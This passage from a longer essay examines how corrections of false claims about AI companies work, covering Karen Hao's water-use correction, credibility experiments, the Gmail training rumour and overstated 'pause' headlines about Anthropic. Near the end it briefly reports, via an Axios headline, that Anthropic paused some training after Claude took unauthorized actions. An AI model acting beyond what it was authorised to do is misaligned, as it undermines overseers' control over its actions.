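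The water comparison that Hao corrected is in her book *Empire of AI*, in a passage about a campaign against Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Chile's capital, Santiago. The original text said that the centre could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. An endnote gave the calculation. Google's environmental report put the centre's use at 169 litres a second, and a year has 31,536,000 seconds:

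169 × 31,536,000 = 5,329,584,000 litres a year

Hao divided this by the residents' water use in 2019, listed in a local water agency document as 5,097,946 litres, and got 1,045.

But the agency's figure was in cubic metres, although the document said litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the residents had used about 5.10 billion litres. The correct calculation is:

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 = 1.045

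At 169 litres a second, the centre would therefore use about 4.5% more water than the residents, not 1,000 times as much.

Dividing the original figure by the number of residents would have exposed the mistake. The figure implies that each person used 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water, for drinking, cooking and washing combined. The corrected figure is about 159 litres. Andy Masley, who blogs about AI and the environment, made essentially this check in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), noting that the average Chilean buys about 180 litres a day. He guessed that someone had mistaken cubic metres for litres.

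Hao replied in the comments that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, she had asked her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, to check the units with the agency, which never answered. Other Chilean journalists and organisations had corroborated the figures, so she kept them. She now asked her collaborator to try again, in person if necessary. On 17 November 2025, Masley wrote in an update that the material Hao had sent confirmed the unit error.

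Hao published her correction on 17 December. She explained the unit error, thanked Masley, took full responsibility and said she had sent her publisher a new sentence. It says that the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year. The next day Masley praised her for correcting the two main problems.

The other problem was the book's claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study it cited gave that range for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. Its estimate for consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about 9% as large. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and described the water as predominantly fresh. The new wording is accurate but omits that most of the water goes back, so readers who don't know the difference between using and consuming water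 could still be misled in the same way.

### Permitted use and actual use

Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 litres a second, which is the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley argues that data centres normally use much less than their permits allow. Masley says Google's site at The Dalles in Oregon had a permit for the same amount but used about a fifth of it, and on that basis estimates that the Cerrillos site would have used about 3.8 million litres a day.

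Hao gives two reasons for keeping the maximum. First, there is no scientific consensus on how much to reduce it for a data centre that hasn't been built, so any particular reduction would be speculation. Second, companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the permitted use at its three existing data centres by 48%.

The choice makes a large difference:

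| | At the permitted maximum | At Masley's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Water used in a year | 5.33 billion litres | 1.39 billion litres |
| Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | 105% | 27% |
| Compared with all water sold by the local system, which serves about 650,000 people | 9.8% | 2.6% |

(Masley gives the yearly total as about 1.77 billion litres, but 3.8 million litres a day comes to 1.39 billion.)

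Hao is right that one site in Oregon is a weak basis for predicting use in Chile. But the centre would use more water than the residents only if it drew at least 96% of its permitted amount, averaged over the year. The words "could use" make her new sentence defensible, but many readers will take it as a forecast. Adding "if it drew the maximum permitted amount all year" would have made the comparison clear without requiring Hao to estimate how far below the maximum actual use would be.

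Masley's claim that the original figure was 4,500 times too high combines the unit error with an adjustment for actual use. Hao accepts only the unit error, so critics of the book would be wrong to say that she admitted an error of that size.

### How Hao's correction compares with the experiments

| Feature | Hao's correction of the Cerrillos figure | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
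| Explains what is wrong and what is true | Yes, with the full calculation | Usually helps, especially after a week |
| Explains how the error arose | Mostly | No detectable extra benefit |
| Puts the correct figure first | No | Little difference overall |
| Puts the false and true claims together | Partly | Lasts best, though extra reading time may explain some of this |
| Tells readers about the change | Yes, in a dated post on her website | Probably better than a silent edit |

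Hao's correction is strong by these standards. Its main weakness is that it never quotes the old sentence. Hao says her comparison was off by a factor of 1,000, then gives the new line. A reader who remembers "a thousand times as much water as the whole town" has to work out that she withdrew that claim. "About the same amount, not 1,000 times as much" would have been easier to remember.

Hao's account of the cause is also incomplete. In the post, she accepts the criticism that checking whether the document's numbers made sense would have prevented the error, but she doesn't mention that she had questioned the units before publication. Including this probably wouldn't have changed what readers believe about Google's water use, but it would have given other writers a more useful warning, because she noticed the problem and went ahead after other people corroborated the numbers.

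Hao doesn't say in her post whether new copies of the book will carry a note about the change. If they don't, the change will in effect be a silent edit for anyone who reads a new copy without seeing her website. New readers never saw the false figure, so they don't need the note, but a silent edit doesn't help people who read the first printing. Nobody has measured what either group now believes.

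### Where the old figure remains

Hardback copies sold before the correction still contain the old comparison and the endnote supporting it. Hao also repeated the comparison in an interview with Tech Policy Press, saying the centre would consume more than a thousand times what residents typically would. Masley quoted this interview in the original criticism, so it shows only how the error spread before the correction. Masley's post also quotes the false sentence, but explains what is wrong with it. In the comments, Hao's first reply still gives the residents' annual use as 5,097,946 litres.

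The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* seems to contain the same unit error. It says that Google's proposed centre in Cerrillos would consume 7.6 million litres a day, "roughly equal to the entire community's annual use". Residents used about 14 million litres a day, so the centre would consume a little over half of their daily use, and their annual use was about 670 times the centre's daily consumption. The report's comparison would be roughly right with the agency's mislabelled figure of 5.1 million litres a year.

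There isn't enough evidence to call this a corrected claim that survived. The page has no date and an earlier version appeared on Project Syndicate, so the article may be older than Hao's correction. The page also gives no source for the comparison, so its author may have used the Chilean document, or another account based on it, instead of Hao's book.

The figure of 7.6 million litres is also hard to explain, because Google's 169 litres a second comes to 14.6 million litres a day, almost twice as much. However, 7.6 million litres is about two million gallons, the daily amount *Empire of AI* gives for another Google proposal, in Uruguay. The author may have confused the two projects, though the number could also come from a different estimate for Cerrillos.

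Explaining the cause of a mistake can help readers spot related ones, which is a good reason to do it even if it doesn't change what most readers believe. Someone who had read Hao's explanation that the document said litres but meant cubic metres could find the error in the Böll sentence in a minute. Knowing only that Hao had withdrawn a "thousand times" claim, they would probably not recognise the sentence as a related mistake, because it compares a day with a year and never mentions a thousand.

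## Who has to issue the correction for it to be believed

Hao corrected her own book. Other corrections come from the accused company, a fact-checker or another campaigner, and readers may believe some of these sources more readily than others. Source credibility is an audience's judgement of a speaker's expertise (whether they can know the truth) and, separately, of their trustworthiness (whether they would tell it).

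In the invented Larkfield story, the engineer who moved the failed safety tests to a new archive knows they still exist, but Larkfield pays her salary. A retired judge with no link to the company may be honest but not know where the tests are. Psychologists have studied whether knowledge or trustworthiness matters more in the person issuing a correction.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci first asked people who had read a retraction why they thought someone had issued it. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) reports that most thought it corrected an honest mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up and were more likely to keep using the original claim.

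Guillory and Geraci then varied who issued the correction in three experiments published in 2013. Participants read that someone had seen a politician take a bribe, and then read a retraction. A corrector who was both expert and trustworthy reduced people's use of the bribery claim. So did a corrector who was only more trustworthy, but one who was only more expert did not. *Testing the role of source credibility on memory for inferences*, Guillory's 2012 doctoral dissertation, describes experiments with the same design and pattern of results.

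The "experts" in this research were an odd choice, though. They included the accused politician and the politician's campaign manager, who knew a lot about the events but had obvious reasons to lie. One of the non-experts was the wife of a political rival.

Ecker and Antonio therefore ran an experiment that defined expertise as knowledge and training. They gave 53 Australian students several short news reports. One report blamed fish deaths in a river on pollution from a nearby mine, and a named person then said that the mine had caused no contamination. The researchers chose the correctors from a list that 80 other people had rated for expertise and trustworthiness. The candidates for the river story included a biologist from the water department and an employee of the mine. Ten minutes after reading, the students answered questions such as whether the mining company deserved a fine.

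| Who issued the retraction | Reliance on the original claim (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.31 |
| Less expert, less trustworthy | 5.04 |
| More expert, less trustworthy | 5.19 |
| Less expert, more trustworthy | 4.37 |
| More expert, more trustworthy | 4.33 |
| The most expert and trustworthy person available | 4.55 |

Trustworthy correctors lowered the score by almost a point, and expertise made no detectable difference. The students rated the "trustworthy" people in the fourth and fifth rows only around the middle of the trustworthiness scale. A corrector whom readers consider moderately honest may therefore do about as well as the most credible person a campaigner could find.

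The finding did not hold up in Ecker and Antonio's next experiment, with 68 students. All the correctors were experts, but some were much more trustworthy than others. Students who never read the false claim scored 3.13, and those who read it without a retraction scored 4.93. The score was 5.24 after a retraction from a trustworthy expert and 5.88 after one from an untrustworthy expert, so neither retraction helped. The researchers suspect that asking students to rate the credibility of every message as they read it made them unusually sceptical. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. *Vaccination against misinformation* also reports that trustworthy correctors did no better than expert ones.

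A source's trustworthiness probably matters more than its expertise, but the evidence is weaker than confident summaries suggest. All of Ecker and Antonio's retractions were denials with no supporting argument. They conclude that a correction has to be persuasive in itself and can't rely only on its source's credibility.

### A corrector with money at stake

Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, suspected that earlier researchers found no benefit from expertise because so many of their experts had an interest in the outcome. They tested this with a version of the warehouse fire in which an investigator withdraws the claim about paint and gas. Some readers learned that the investigator had handled hundreds of fires, and others that this was his first. Some also learned that he owned a lot of stock in the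 company whose warehouse burned, and that the stock would fall sharply if the paint had been there.

In the first study, with 226 online workers, owning the stock lowered Anderson's trustworthiness rating by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. The second study, with 353 students, also varied his reputation, describing him either as a man of integrity who told the truth even when it hurt him or as someone rumoured to lie for personal gain. The table shows how much each advantage helped, in points on a seven-point scale.

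| Advantage | What improved | Anderson owns no stock | Anderson owns stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rather than novice | Belief in his retraction | 0.7 | None |
| Expert rather than novice | Disbelief in the paint claim | 0.7 | None |
| Honest rather than dishonest reputation | Belief in his retraction | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Honest rather than dishonest reputation | Disbelief in the paint claim | 0.7 | 0.1 (could be chance) |

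So expertise helped only when Anderson had nothing to gain. A reputation for honesty made his retraction more believable even when he owned stock, but it hardly changed whether people thought the paint had been there. If the same applies to AI companies, Google would gain little by having a distinguished engineer deny an accusation. A record of honesty would make the denial more believable, but might not remove the suspicion.

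Everyone in these studies read a retraction, so the studies can't show whether a denial from someone with money at stake is better than silence. The stock also made no detectable difference to how often the students in the second study mentioned paint when they explained the fire in their own words. Ecker and Antonio's first experiment found roughly the opposite pattern. The corrector affected what people inferred, but not how much they said they believed the retraction. Both papers suggest that the source can matter, but their results differ on which measure of a correction's success it affects.

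### Four possible correctors

The person who made the error seems to be a good choice to issue the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found in their meta-analysis that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. The experiments they compared may also have differed in other ways, so the advantage may not be entirely due to the corrector. But there are good reasons to expect the source to have some advantage. Readers have to decide whom to believe when a fact-checker contradicts a campaigner, but if the campaigner withdraws the claim, there may be nobody left defending it. Readers who trusted the campaigner's accusation also have the same reason to trust the withdrawal. And people seldom admit a mistake without a reason, because it is embarrassing.

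But self-correction does not always work. In Johnson and Seifert's warehouse story, the investigator who passed on the claim about the paint later withdrew it, and the withdrawal had almost no effect. Readers may suspect, as with Pellworth, that someone forced the accuser to back down.

The accused company usually has the best access to the facts and the strongest reason to misstate them. Direct evidence about company denials is scarce. In the studies of worm-meat rumours described earlier, denials did not make people more willing to eat at the restaurants. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found that corrections had a smaller effect on misinformation about marketing (a correlation of .18) than about health (.27), and a smaller effect still for politics (.15). The marketing average isn't limited to companies defending themselves, so it only weakly suggests that their denials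 work poorly.

Susmann and Wegener's results suggest that independent checkers, who have no stake in the outcome, should mention their qualifications. Organisations may also correct misinformation more effectively than individuals. Ecker and Antonio cite two studies in which health agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did so. In one of them, the news agency Reuters was as effective as the health agency, so medical expertise was probably not the main reason. Independent checkers usually have limited access to information about AI companies. Someone outside Google can read its policies but can't normally inspect the data it used to train a model. A checker whom readers prefer to the company may therefore only be repeating the company's own account.

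The last candidate is someone readers expect to side with the accuser. The best-known evidence comes from Berinsky's *What Works*, a 2017 summary of research on the false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would set up "death panels". These panels would supposedly allocate care to elderly and sick people according to their worth to society. Some participants read only the rumour. Others also read quotations rejecting it from experts at the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Two other groups read a rejection from a Democratic or a Republican politician.

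Berinsky reports that the Republican's correction worked best, among both Republicans and Democrats. A Republican had a political reason to let a damaging rumour about a Democratic law spread, so the denial was more convincing. A week later, people who had read that denial were still more likely to reject the rumour, but the other corrections no longer had an effect. Nyhan and Reifler likewise found that corrections persuade people most when neither the news outlet nor the expert seems politically aligned with what the correction says.

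The Republican's advantage was less clear than this summary suggests. Among all 1,596 people in the first experiment, each of the three corrections raised rejection of the rumour by about ten percentage points, with no detectable difference between them. The Republican's correction stood out only among the 876 people who had passed two attention checks, and even there its lead over the experts alone was borderline significant. People who read the Republican's correction had also read the experts', so part of the benefit may have come from getting an additional correction.

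For a false accusation against Google, the equivalent of the Republican politician would be a known critic of Google who says the company is innocent this time. A critic's correction is unexpected only if it favours the company. ControlAI's correction of the headlines about Anthropic and a pause made Anthropic look less cautious, which readers would expect from a group campaigning against the company's plans.

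### Is it a bias to distrust a denial?

Guilty and innocent companies both have reasons to deny an accusation, so a denial alone does little to distinguish them. In the Pellworth example, 120 of the 200 accused companies (60%) were guilty. Suppose each accused company now stays silent, issues a bare denial, or issues a denial with a record that outsiders can check.

| Response | Guilty companies (of 120) | Innocent companies (of 80) | Probability that a company giving this response is guilty |
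|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 24 | 4 | 86% |
| Bare denial | 84 | 44 | 66% |
| Denial with a checkable record | 12 | 32 | 27% |

With these invented numbers, a reader who is unmoved by a bare denial is not biased. The denial even makes guilt slightly more likely, because some innocent companies would have produced a record instead. The company should still reply, since silence looks worse. The checkable denial is more convincing than the campaigner's unexplained withdrawal, which left the probability at 33%, so good evidence can be worth more than a bare retraction from the accuser even when it comes from a company with a stake in the outcome.

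Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, tested whether a retraction's effect depends on how credible its source is compared with the source of the original claim. In two experiments with 151 and 146 participants, they separately varied the credibility of the person who made a claim and of the person who withdrew it. When the person who made the claim was more credible, the claim still had a strong influence after the retraction (a *d* above 0.82 compared with people who had seen neither message). When the person who withdrew the claim was more credible, Schaper and Bayen found no continued influence.

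This is roughly what a sensible reader would do. But in the second experiment, the claim also kept some influence when the two people were equally credible (a *d* above 0.51). Hey and colleagues argue that this can't be rational and attribute it to memory errors. That is probably right if equally credible reports should cancel out, but readers might reasonably suspect that even honest people sometimes withdraw true claims.

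Distrust of a company is unreasonable when nothing could reduce it. A reader who treats a denial backed by published records the same as an unsupported one is ignoring evidence. It is also unfair to consider only the company's interests, since campaign groups use alarming claims to raise money, news sites use them to attract readers, and some firms that warn about privacy sell privacy products.

### The Gmail claim

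In November 2025, a false claim spread that Google had begun using people's private Gmail messages to train its AI models. Within about three days, the claim had gone viral, Google had denied it, and a firm that had helped spread it had published a correction.

The technology YouTuber Dave Jones posted the warning on X. TechSpot (2025) dates the post to 19 November and PPC Land (2025) to the 20th, perhaps because of time zones. Jones wrote that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" users to letting it access their messages and attachments. PPC Land puts the post's audience at 7.9 million.

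The security firm Malwarebytes wrote in the original version of its 20 November article that Google had reportedly started opting users in to let Gmail access all their private messages and attachments "for training its AI models". A few lines later, it stated as fact that Google was using real email content. The writer had noticed that the settings were off in his own account, but he took this as a sign that Google was introducing the change gradually, though it was also evidence that there had been no change.

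On 21 November, Google spokesperson Jenny Thomson told The Verge that the reports were misleading (VICE, 2025), and Gmail's account on X made the same points late that evening. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025) reproduces the post, which said that Google had not changed anyone's settings, that Gmail's smart features had existed for many years, and that Google does not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model.

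Malwarebytes added a dated correction to its article on 22 November, saying that it had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding". It said it had made the mistake partly because Google had recently rewritten the settings and made them more prominent, which made old features look new. It also said the wording was vague, and that "smart" suggested AI at a time when Google was adding Gemini to many of its products. Malwarebytes said it had changed its view after looking more closely at Google's documentation and other reporting.

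This explanation is unusually informative and would help readers avoid the same mistake with another company's settings. It puts more of the blame on Google's wording than on Malwarebytes's checking, although "closer look" implies that Malwarebytes did not check carefully enough the first time.

### What Google denied and what remained true

Google denied something quite specific, and several related claims were true or remained unsettled.

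| Claim | Status after the correction |
|---|---|
| Google trains Gemini on Gmail content | Google denied it, and Malwarebytes withdrew its broader claim about AI training |
| Google had just changed users' settings | Google denied it, though it had changed the wording and placement |
| Gmail's smart features process people's messages | True, for purposes such as spam filtering, sorting and writing suggestions |
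| Users have to switch the smart features on themselves | Google says so, but some users reported finding them already on |
| Google trains models other than Gemini on Gmail content | Google's short statement did not address this |

Someone who concluded from the denial that no Google software processes their email would therefore have replaced one false belief with another. The denial also became broader as people repeated it. Google's statement mentioned only Gemini. Malwarebytes wrote that scanning email for smart features is not the same as training Google's "generative AI models", and BGR summarised this as Google not using Gmail data to train "the AI". These broader versions may well be true, but Google's short statement doesn't establish them.

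A commenter on Slashdot's *Google Denies 'Misleading' Reports of Gmail Using Your Emails To Train AI* (2025) pointed out that Google's denial did not mention using the data to target advertisements. The viral claim was about AI training, so this omission is very weak evidence that Google was hiding something, though it is sensible to ask what a company's denial leaves out.

The corrected Malwarebytes article still repeats parts of the error. The body says that, according to reports, Google "has started" opting users in to the smart features, but the note above it says the settings aren't new. The instructions for switching them off warn readers not to miss a step, "or AI training may continue". A reader who skips the note and follows the instructions will still come across the claim that the note withdraws.

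### After the correction

Uncorrected copies of the claim stayed online for months. Windows Report's *Google is Quietly Letting Gmail Read Your Emails for AI Training*, which cites Malwarebytes, showed no correction in March 2026. Another site still displayed Malwarebytes's original text in June 2026. These pages show that a correction doesn't reach every copy of an error, but they aren't evidence that anyone who read the correction kept believing the claim.

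Malwarebytes, citing Bloomberg, mentions a proposed class action in California which alleges that Google gave Gemini access to Gmail, Chat and Meet without proper consent. The case was already public when Malwarebytes published its correction, so it isn't evidence that the claim persisted after being corrected. The lawsuit also concerns access to data, not training, and Gemini could read an email to summarise it without Google using that email to train a model. The lawsuit therefore doesn't support the viral claim, although Google's denial of that claim doesn't address the lawsuit's allegation either.

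One social media user also explained that the claim was false, while insisting that this was not a defence of Google and that moving away from Gmail could still be reasonable. The user was worried that people were switching off useful features for no reason. This user resembles Berinsky's Republican politician, because someone who thinks leaving Gmail could be reasonable has no obvious motive to clear Google. But nobody measured whether that post persuaded more people than Google's did.

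### Whom did readers believe?

The story may seem to show that people doubted Google until Malwarebytes backed down, and news coverage gives this reading some support. VICE mentioned that the site behind the claim "has retracted its claim, too", and BGR also reported the retraction alongside Google's statement. A denial is much easier for a journalist to report as fact when the accuser accepts it.

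However, the retraction was less independent of the denial than it looks. Malwarebytes had relied partly on Google's own documentation and could not inspect Gemini's training data. Its retraction is good evidence that it had misread the settings. It is much weaker evidence about what Google does with email, because readers of both statements were still relying largely on Google's word for that. They had some reason to accept it, since a false public statement about private email could seriously harm Google if it came out.

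Malwarebytes also had several of the qualities that the experiments try to separate. It was correcting its own mistake, it had relevant expertise, and it had no commercial reason to clear Google. If anything, it stood to gain from leaving readers worried, because the article ends with an advertisement for its own privacy software. If the correction was persuasive, any of these qualities could have been the reason.

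Whether Malwarebytes counts as the source of the error depends on what the reader had seen. VICE says the uproar began with Malwarebytes's article, but Jones's post came first, and Windows Report credits Jones with spotting the supposed change. To people who had seen only Jones's post, Malwarebytes was an outside expert rather than an accuser admitting a mistake, so Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about self-correction would not apply to them.

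Google's denial and Malwarebytes' retraction came only a day apart. Many people probably read both in the same news story, and nobody surveyed Gmail users in the hours between them. The case therefore can't show how many people Google would have convinced by itself, or how many more believed the denial once Malwarebytes agreed.

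## Headlines that overstate, and corrections that readers never see

Malwarebytes got the facts wrong in the text of its article. Other articles are accurate except for the headline. Experiments suggest that reading the text only partly corrects the false impression a headline gives, and people who never read past the headline don't see the correct version.

### Accurate articles under misleading headlines

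*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested what people remembered and inferred after reading factual news articles and opinion pieces. Some headlines matched the article's main point, while others emphasised a secondary detail. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that the first experiment had 51 participants, who scored 46% after misleading headlines and 58% after accurate ones.

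The damage done by misleading headlines depended on the kind of article, according to a New Yorker summary quoted in *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat. One factual article described two opposing trends in burglary, and readers more easily remembered whichever trend was in the headline. But their inferences stayed sound, apparently because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to notice and allow for it. Misleading headlines on opinion pieces did distort readers' inferences.

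In a second experiment, the articles included a photograph of one person in the story. The headline and opening paragraph affected how participants judged the face, even when the headline was about someone else. A photograph of Anthropic's chief executive above a story about an accident at OpenAI could therefore do him some harm, though nobody has tested that.

Ecker and colleagues think that a headline steers how people read the rest of the article, and that people then struggle to revise their first impression. That difficulty resembles continued influence, with the article acting as the correction.

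Those headlines misplace the emphasis, which is a different fault from exaggeration. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* describes experiments on exaggerated headlines, one with 1,674 people, and finds that accurate text in the article is not enough to correct them. It also cites evidence that most readers spend more time on headlines than on full articles.

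### From "the option" to "a global freeze"

The pause headlines of June 2026 are a good example, because anyone can compare them with their source. Anthropic argued roughly as follows in its blog post:

1. Slowing AI development would probably be good, if it could be done effectively.
2. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.
3. The world should therefore have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.
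4. A meaningful pause would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped.
5. If the means of verification existed and the other leading developers verifiably slowed or paused, Anthropic expects that it would do so too.
6. In the meantime, Anthropic will research how to build such systems and bring people together to discuss them.

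Nothing in this asks anyone to stop training models now.

Much of the coverage came from a few stories that many outlets reprinted under their own headlines. The news agency AFP began its report by saying that Anthropic had "suggested a global pause". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reprints that report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) has almost the same opening. The web address of the Straits Times page contains "pause". News sites often keep the old address when they rewrite a headline, so the paper probably changed "pause" to the stronger "freeze" that morning.

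The text of these two articles didn't correct the headline either. Both opened with an overstated sentence and only later gave the exact quotation about having the option. The difference between a pause and the option to pause is also much easier to miss than the difference between two opposite burglary trends.

Two stations published the same CNN story under different headlines. The Philadelphia television station 6abc ran it as *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026), and the headline went on to say that the company "calls for global freeze on development". KEYT, a Californian station, ran Isidore's text as *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*, and its headline mentioned neither a freeze nor a pause. We would know more about how the word "freeze" affected readers if anyone had surveyed the two audiences.

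Other outlets were more careful. On the day 6abc announced a global freeze, people in the same city could read The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Lack of space was not a good excuse for the error. At eleven words, The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) is one word shorter than SiliconANGLE's headline, and the word "button" makes it accurate.

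Good Morning America's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development* (2026) may be the boldest version. According to its summary, the company warned that "we need to pause development" before AI can build itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also used "urges a global pause" in the headline, but explained in the fourth paragraph that Anthropic wanted this only if several leading labs in several countries stopped together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* has a careful subheading about preparing for a slowdown.

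| Wording | Where it appeared | Makes clear that the pause is only an option | Mentions slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| "global freeze" | The Straits Times, 6abc | No | No |
| "global pause" | SiliconANGLE, Nolan, Good Morning America | No | No |
| "AI pause button" | The Business Times | Yes | No |
| "coordination to allow for a 'pause'" | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Yes | No |
| "prepare for a coordinated slowdown" | Scientific American | Yes | Yes |

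Even Scientific American refers to "the call for a pause" further down. A writer who understands the distinction can still drop it when they need a short way to refer to the proposal.

### Could the headlines be a fair summary?

There is a reasonable case that headlines saying Anthropic called for a slowdown were accurate. Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good and that it expected to join one. People also use "call for" loosely. They would say a politician who wants a ceasefire, provided both sides stop shooting, is calling for a ceasefire, and few would expect a headline to include the condition.

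Other statements by the blog post's authors help this case a little. SiliconANGLE quotes, as part of the post, a passage lamenting that without "a coordinated, global slowdown", companies are developing powerful technology at breakneck speed. But the Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima attributes the passage to a lecture that Jack Clark, one of the post's two authors, had given in London the month before. That makes it good evidence of what Clark thinks, but weaker evidence of what the company called for in June.

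The ceasefire comparison doesn't quite fit, though, because the politician wants both sides to stop today, while Anthropic wanted the world to develop a way of stopping that it might or might not use later. Clark made much the same point to CNN, saying the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option". So "calls for a global pause" somewhat overstated Anthropic's position, and "freeze" overstated it more.

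ControlAI published its correctly titled rebuttal, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, the following week. The rebuttal also rejected similar claims about OpenAI, which had just proposed an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed".

Some readers fairly objected online that ControlAI had called the post vague after quoting very little of it. ControlAI quoted the sentence about having the option, but left out Anthropic's statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others verifiably did. That statement is the best evidence against ControlAI's reading. It is an expectation rather than a promise, but readers needed it to judge the post.

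ControlAI also quoted selectively from Clark's CNN interview. It reported that he began his answer about a pause with "We're going to keep building it", but not that he went on to wish for a brake pedal. It said he had sidestepped the danger of losing control, although Isidore quotes him asking how people could "maintain control over fleets of scientists" much larger and faster than any before. He did spend most of that answer on whether people could trust and verify these systems, so "sidestepped" has some basis, but ControlAI didn't report that he had raised the subject of control.

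Finally, ControlAI accused the companies of "making no concrete commitments". Anthropic had committed to holding discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies, and to publishing what came out of them. This commitment is small and far from a pause, but outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

ControlAI was therefore right about the headlines but overstated its case about the company. A reader who believed the headlines and then all of the rebuttal would have gone from thinking Anthropic wanted everyone to stop to thinking its interest in slowing down was only for show, while the post supports a view in between.

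### The headlines after June

At least three outlets kept their wording for some time after the rebuttal. Nolan's article still had "urges a global pause" in its headline on 4 December 2026, with no correction note. SiliconANGLE had not changed its headline by July, nor had TechCentral.ie by August.

The claim also kept spreading. On 7 June, the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, wrote that Anthropic was trying to revive the AI pause, though it quoted the passage about the option at length. On 16 June, Tham's Straits Times article *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* (2026) said that Anthropic had "called for a global pause". A day later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said that the company had called on the leading labs to slow down or temporarily pause.

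The last two appeared after ControlAI's rebuttal, but nothing suggests that either writer had seen it, so they aren't evidence of continued influence. More likely, the correction never reached the writers.

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and some journalists made the same mistake again. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said the letter was "not a call to stop", and accurately described Anthropic's June proposal as a call for a verifiable way to pause. Fortune (2026), which had published Nolan's headline in June, wrote that the employees wanted tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". But CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI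 companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Even a perfect correction of the June headlines would not have prevented this error, because it was a new claim about a different document.

Bernie Sanders, an American senator who himself wants a pause, described the employees' request correctly. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August, Sanders (2026) called it a request for "a pause button", then made his own demand that the companies pause.

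Sanders's accusation that they had betrayed their commitments was less well supported. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. But Nolan reports that Anthropic had overhauled that policy in February 2026 and scrapped its central commitment, never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Sanders could fairly have criticised Anthropic for weakening its pledge, but quoting the old version without mentioning the change makes it sound as if the company still claimed to be bound by it.

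By September, it had become accurate to report a limited pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for several weeks. OpenAI had committed to pausing its own for two weeks. ControlAI's June article predates these pauses, so it can't be used to correct reports of them.

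### How many readers a correction reaches

Outside the laboratory, the share of the total damage that a correction repairs depends on two things, which multiply:

share repaired = share of the audience reached × share of the damage repaired in those people

The correction in the invented Larkfield survey repaired 60% of the damage to trust. If it reached a tenth of the people who had seen the accusation, it would repair 6% of the total damage. A clumsy correction that repaired 30% of the damage in each reader but reached half the audience would repair 15%. These estimates may be optimistic, because people who see corrections are probably more careful readers than those who don't.

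Even a well-funded correction can leave many people misinformed. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) discusses the mouthwash Listerine, which its makers had advertised for decades as a protection against colds. An American regulator forced the company to withdraw the claim in its own advertisements, which ran for 16 months on a budget of $10 million. Belief in the claim fell, but 42% of Listerine users still thought the company was promoting it as a cold remedy. Presumably some had missed the correction and others had seen it and forgotten. Few people who correct claims about AI companies have $10 million or control the channel that spread the error.

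Web browsing data from around the 2016 US presidential election show the problem more directly. In *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2018) found that about a quarter of Americans read something from a national fact-checking site, but fact-checks of false stories almost never reached the people who had read those stories.

Attaching the correction to the error ought to help. On the social network X, volunteers can write a short "Community Note" about a misleading post. X displays it beneath the post if enough contributors rate it helpful, including people who usually disagree with each other. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received notes with estimates of how the same posts would have spread without them. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note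 appeared, but by only about 12% over the post's whole life.

Those two figures suggest that most sharing happens before a note appears. If a note prevents 46% of the reposts that would have followed it, and this amounts to 12% of all reposts, then only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared (0.12 ÷ 0.46 = 0.26). This is a rough calculation from averages. The figures measure sharing, not belief, so they don't show how many people who read a note accepted it.

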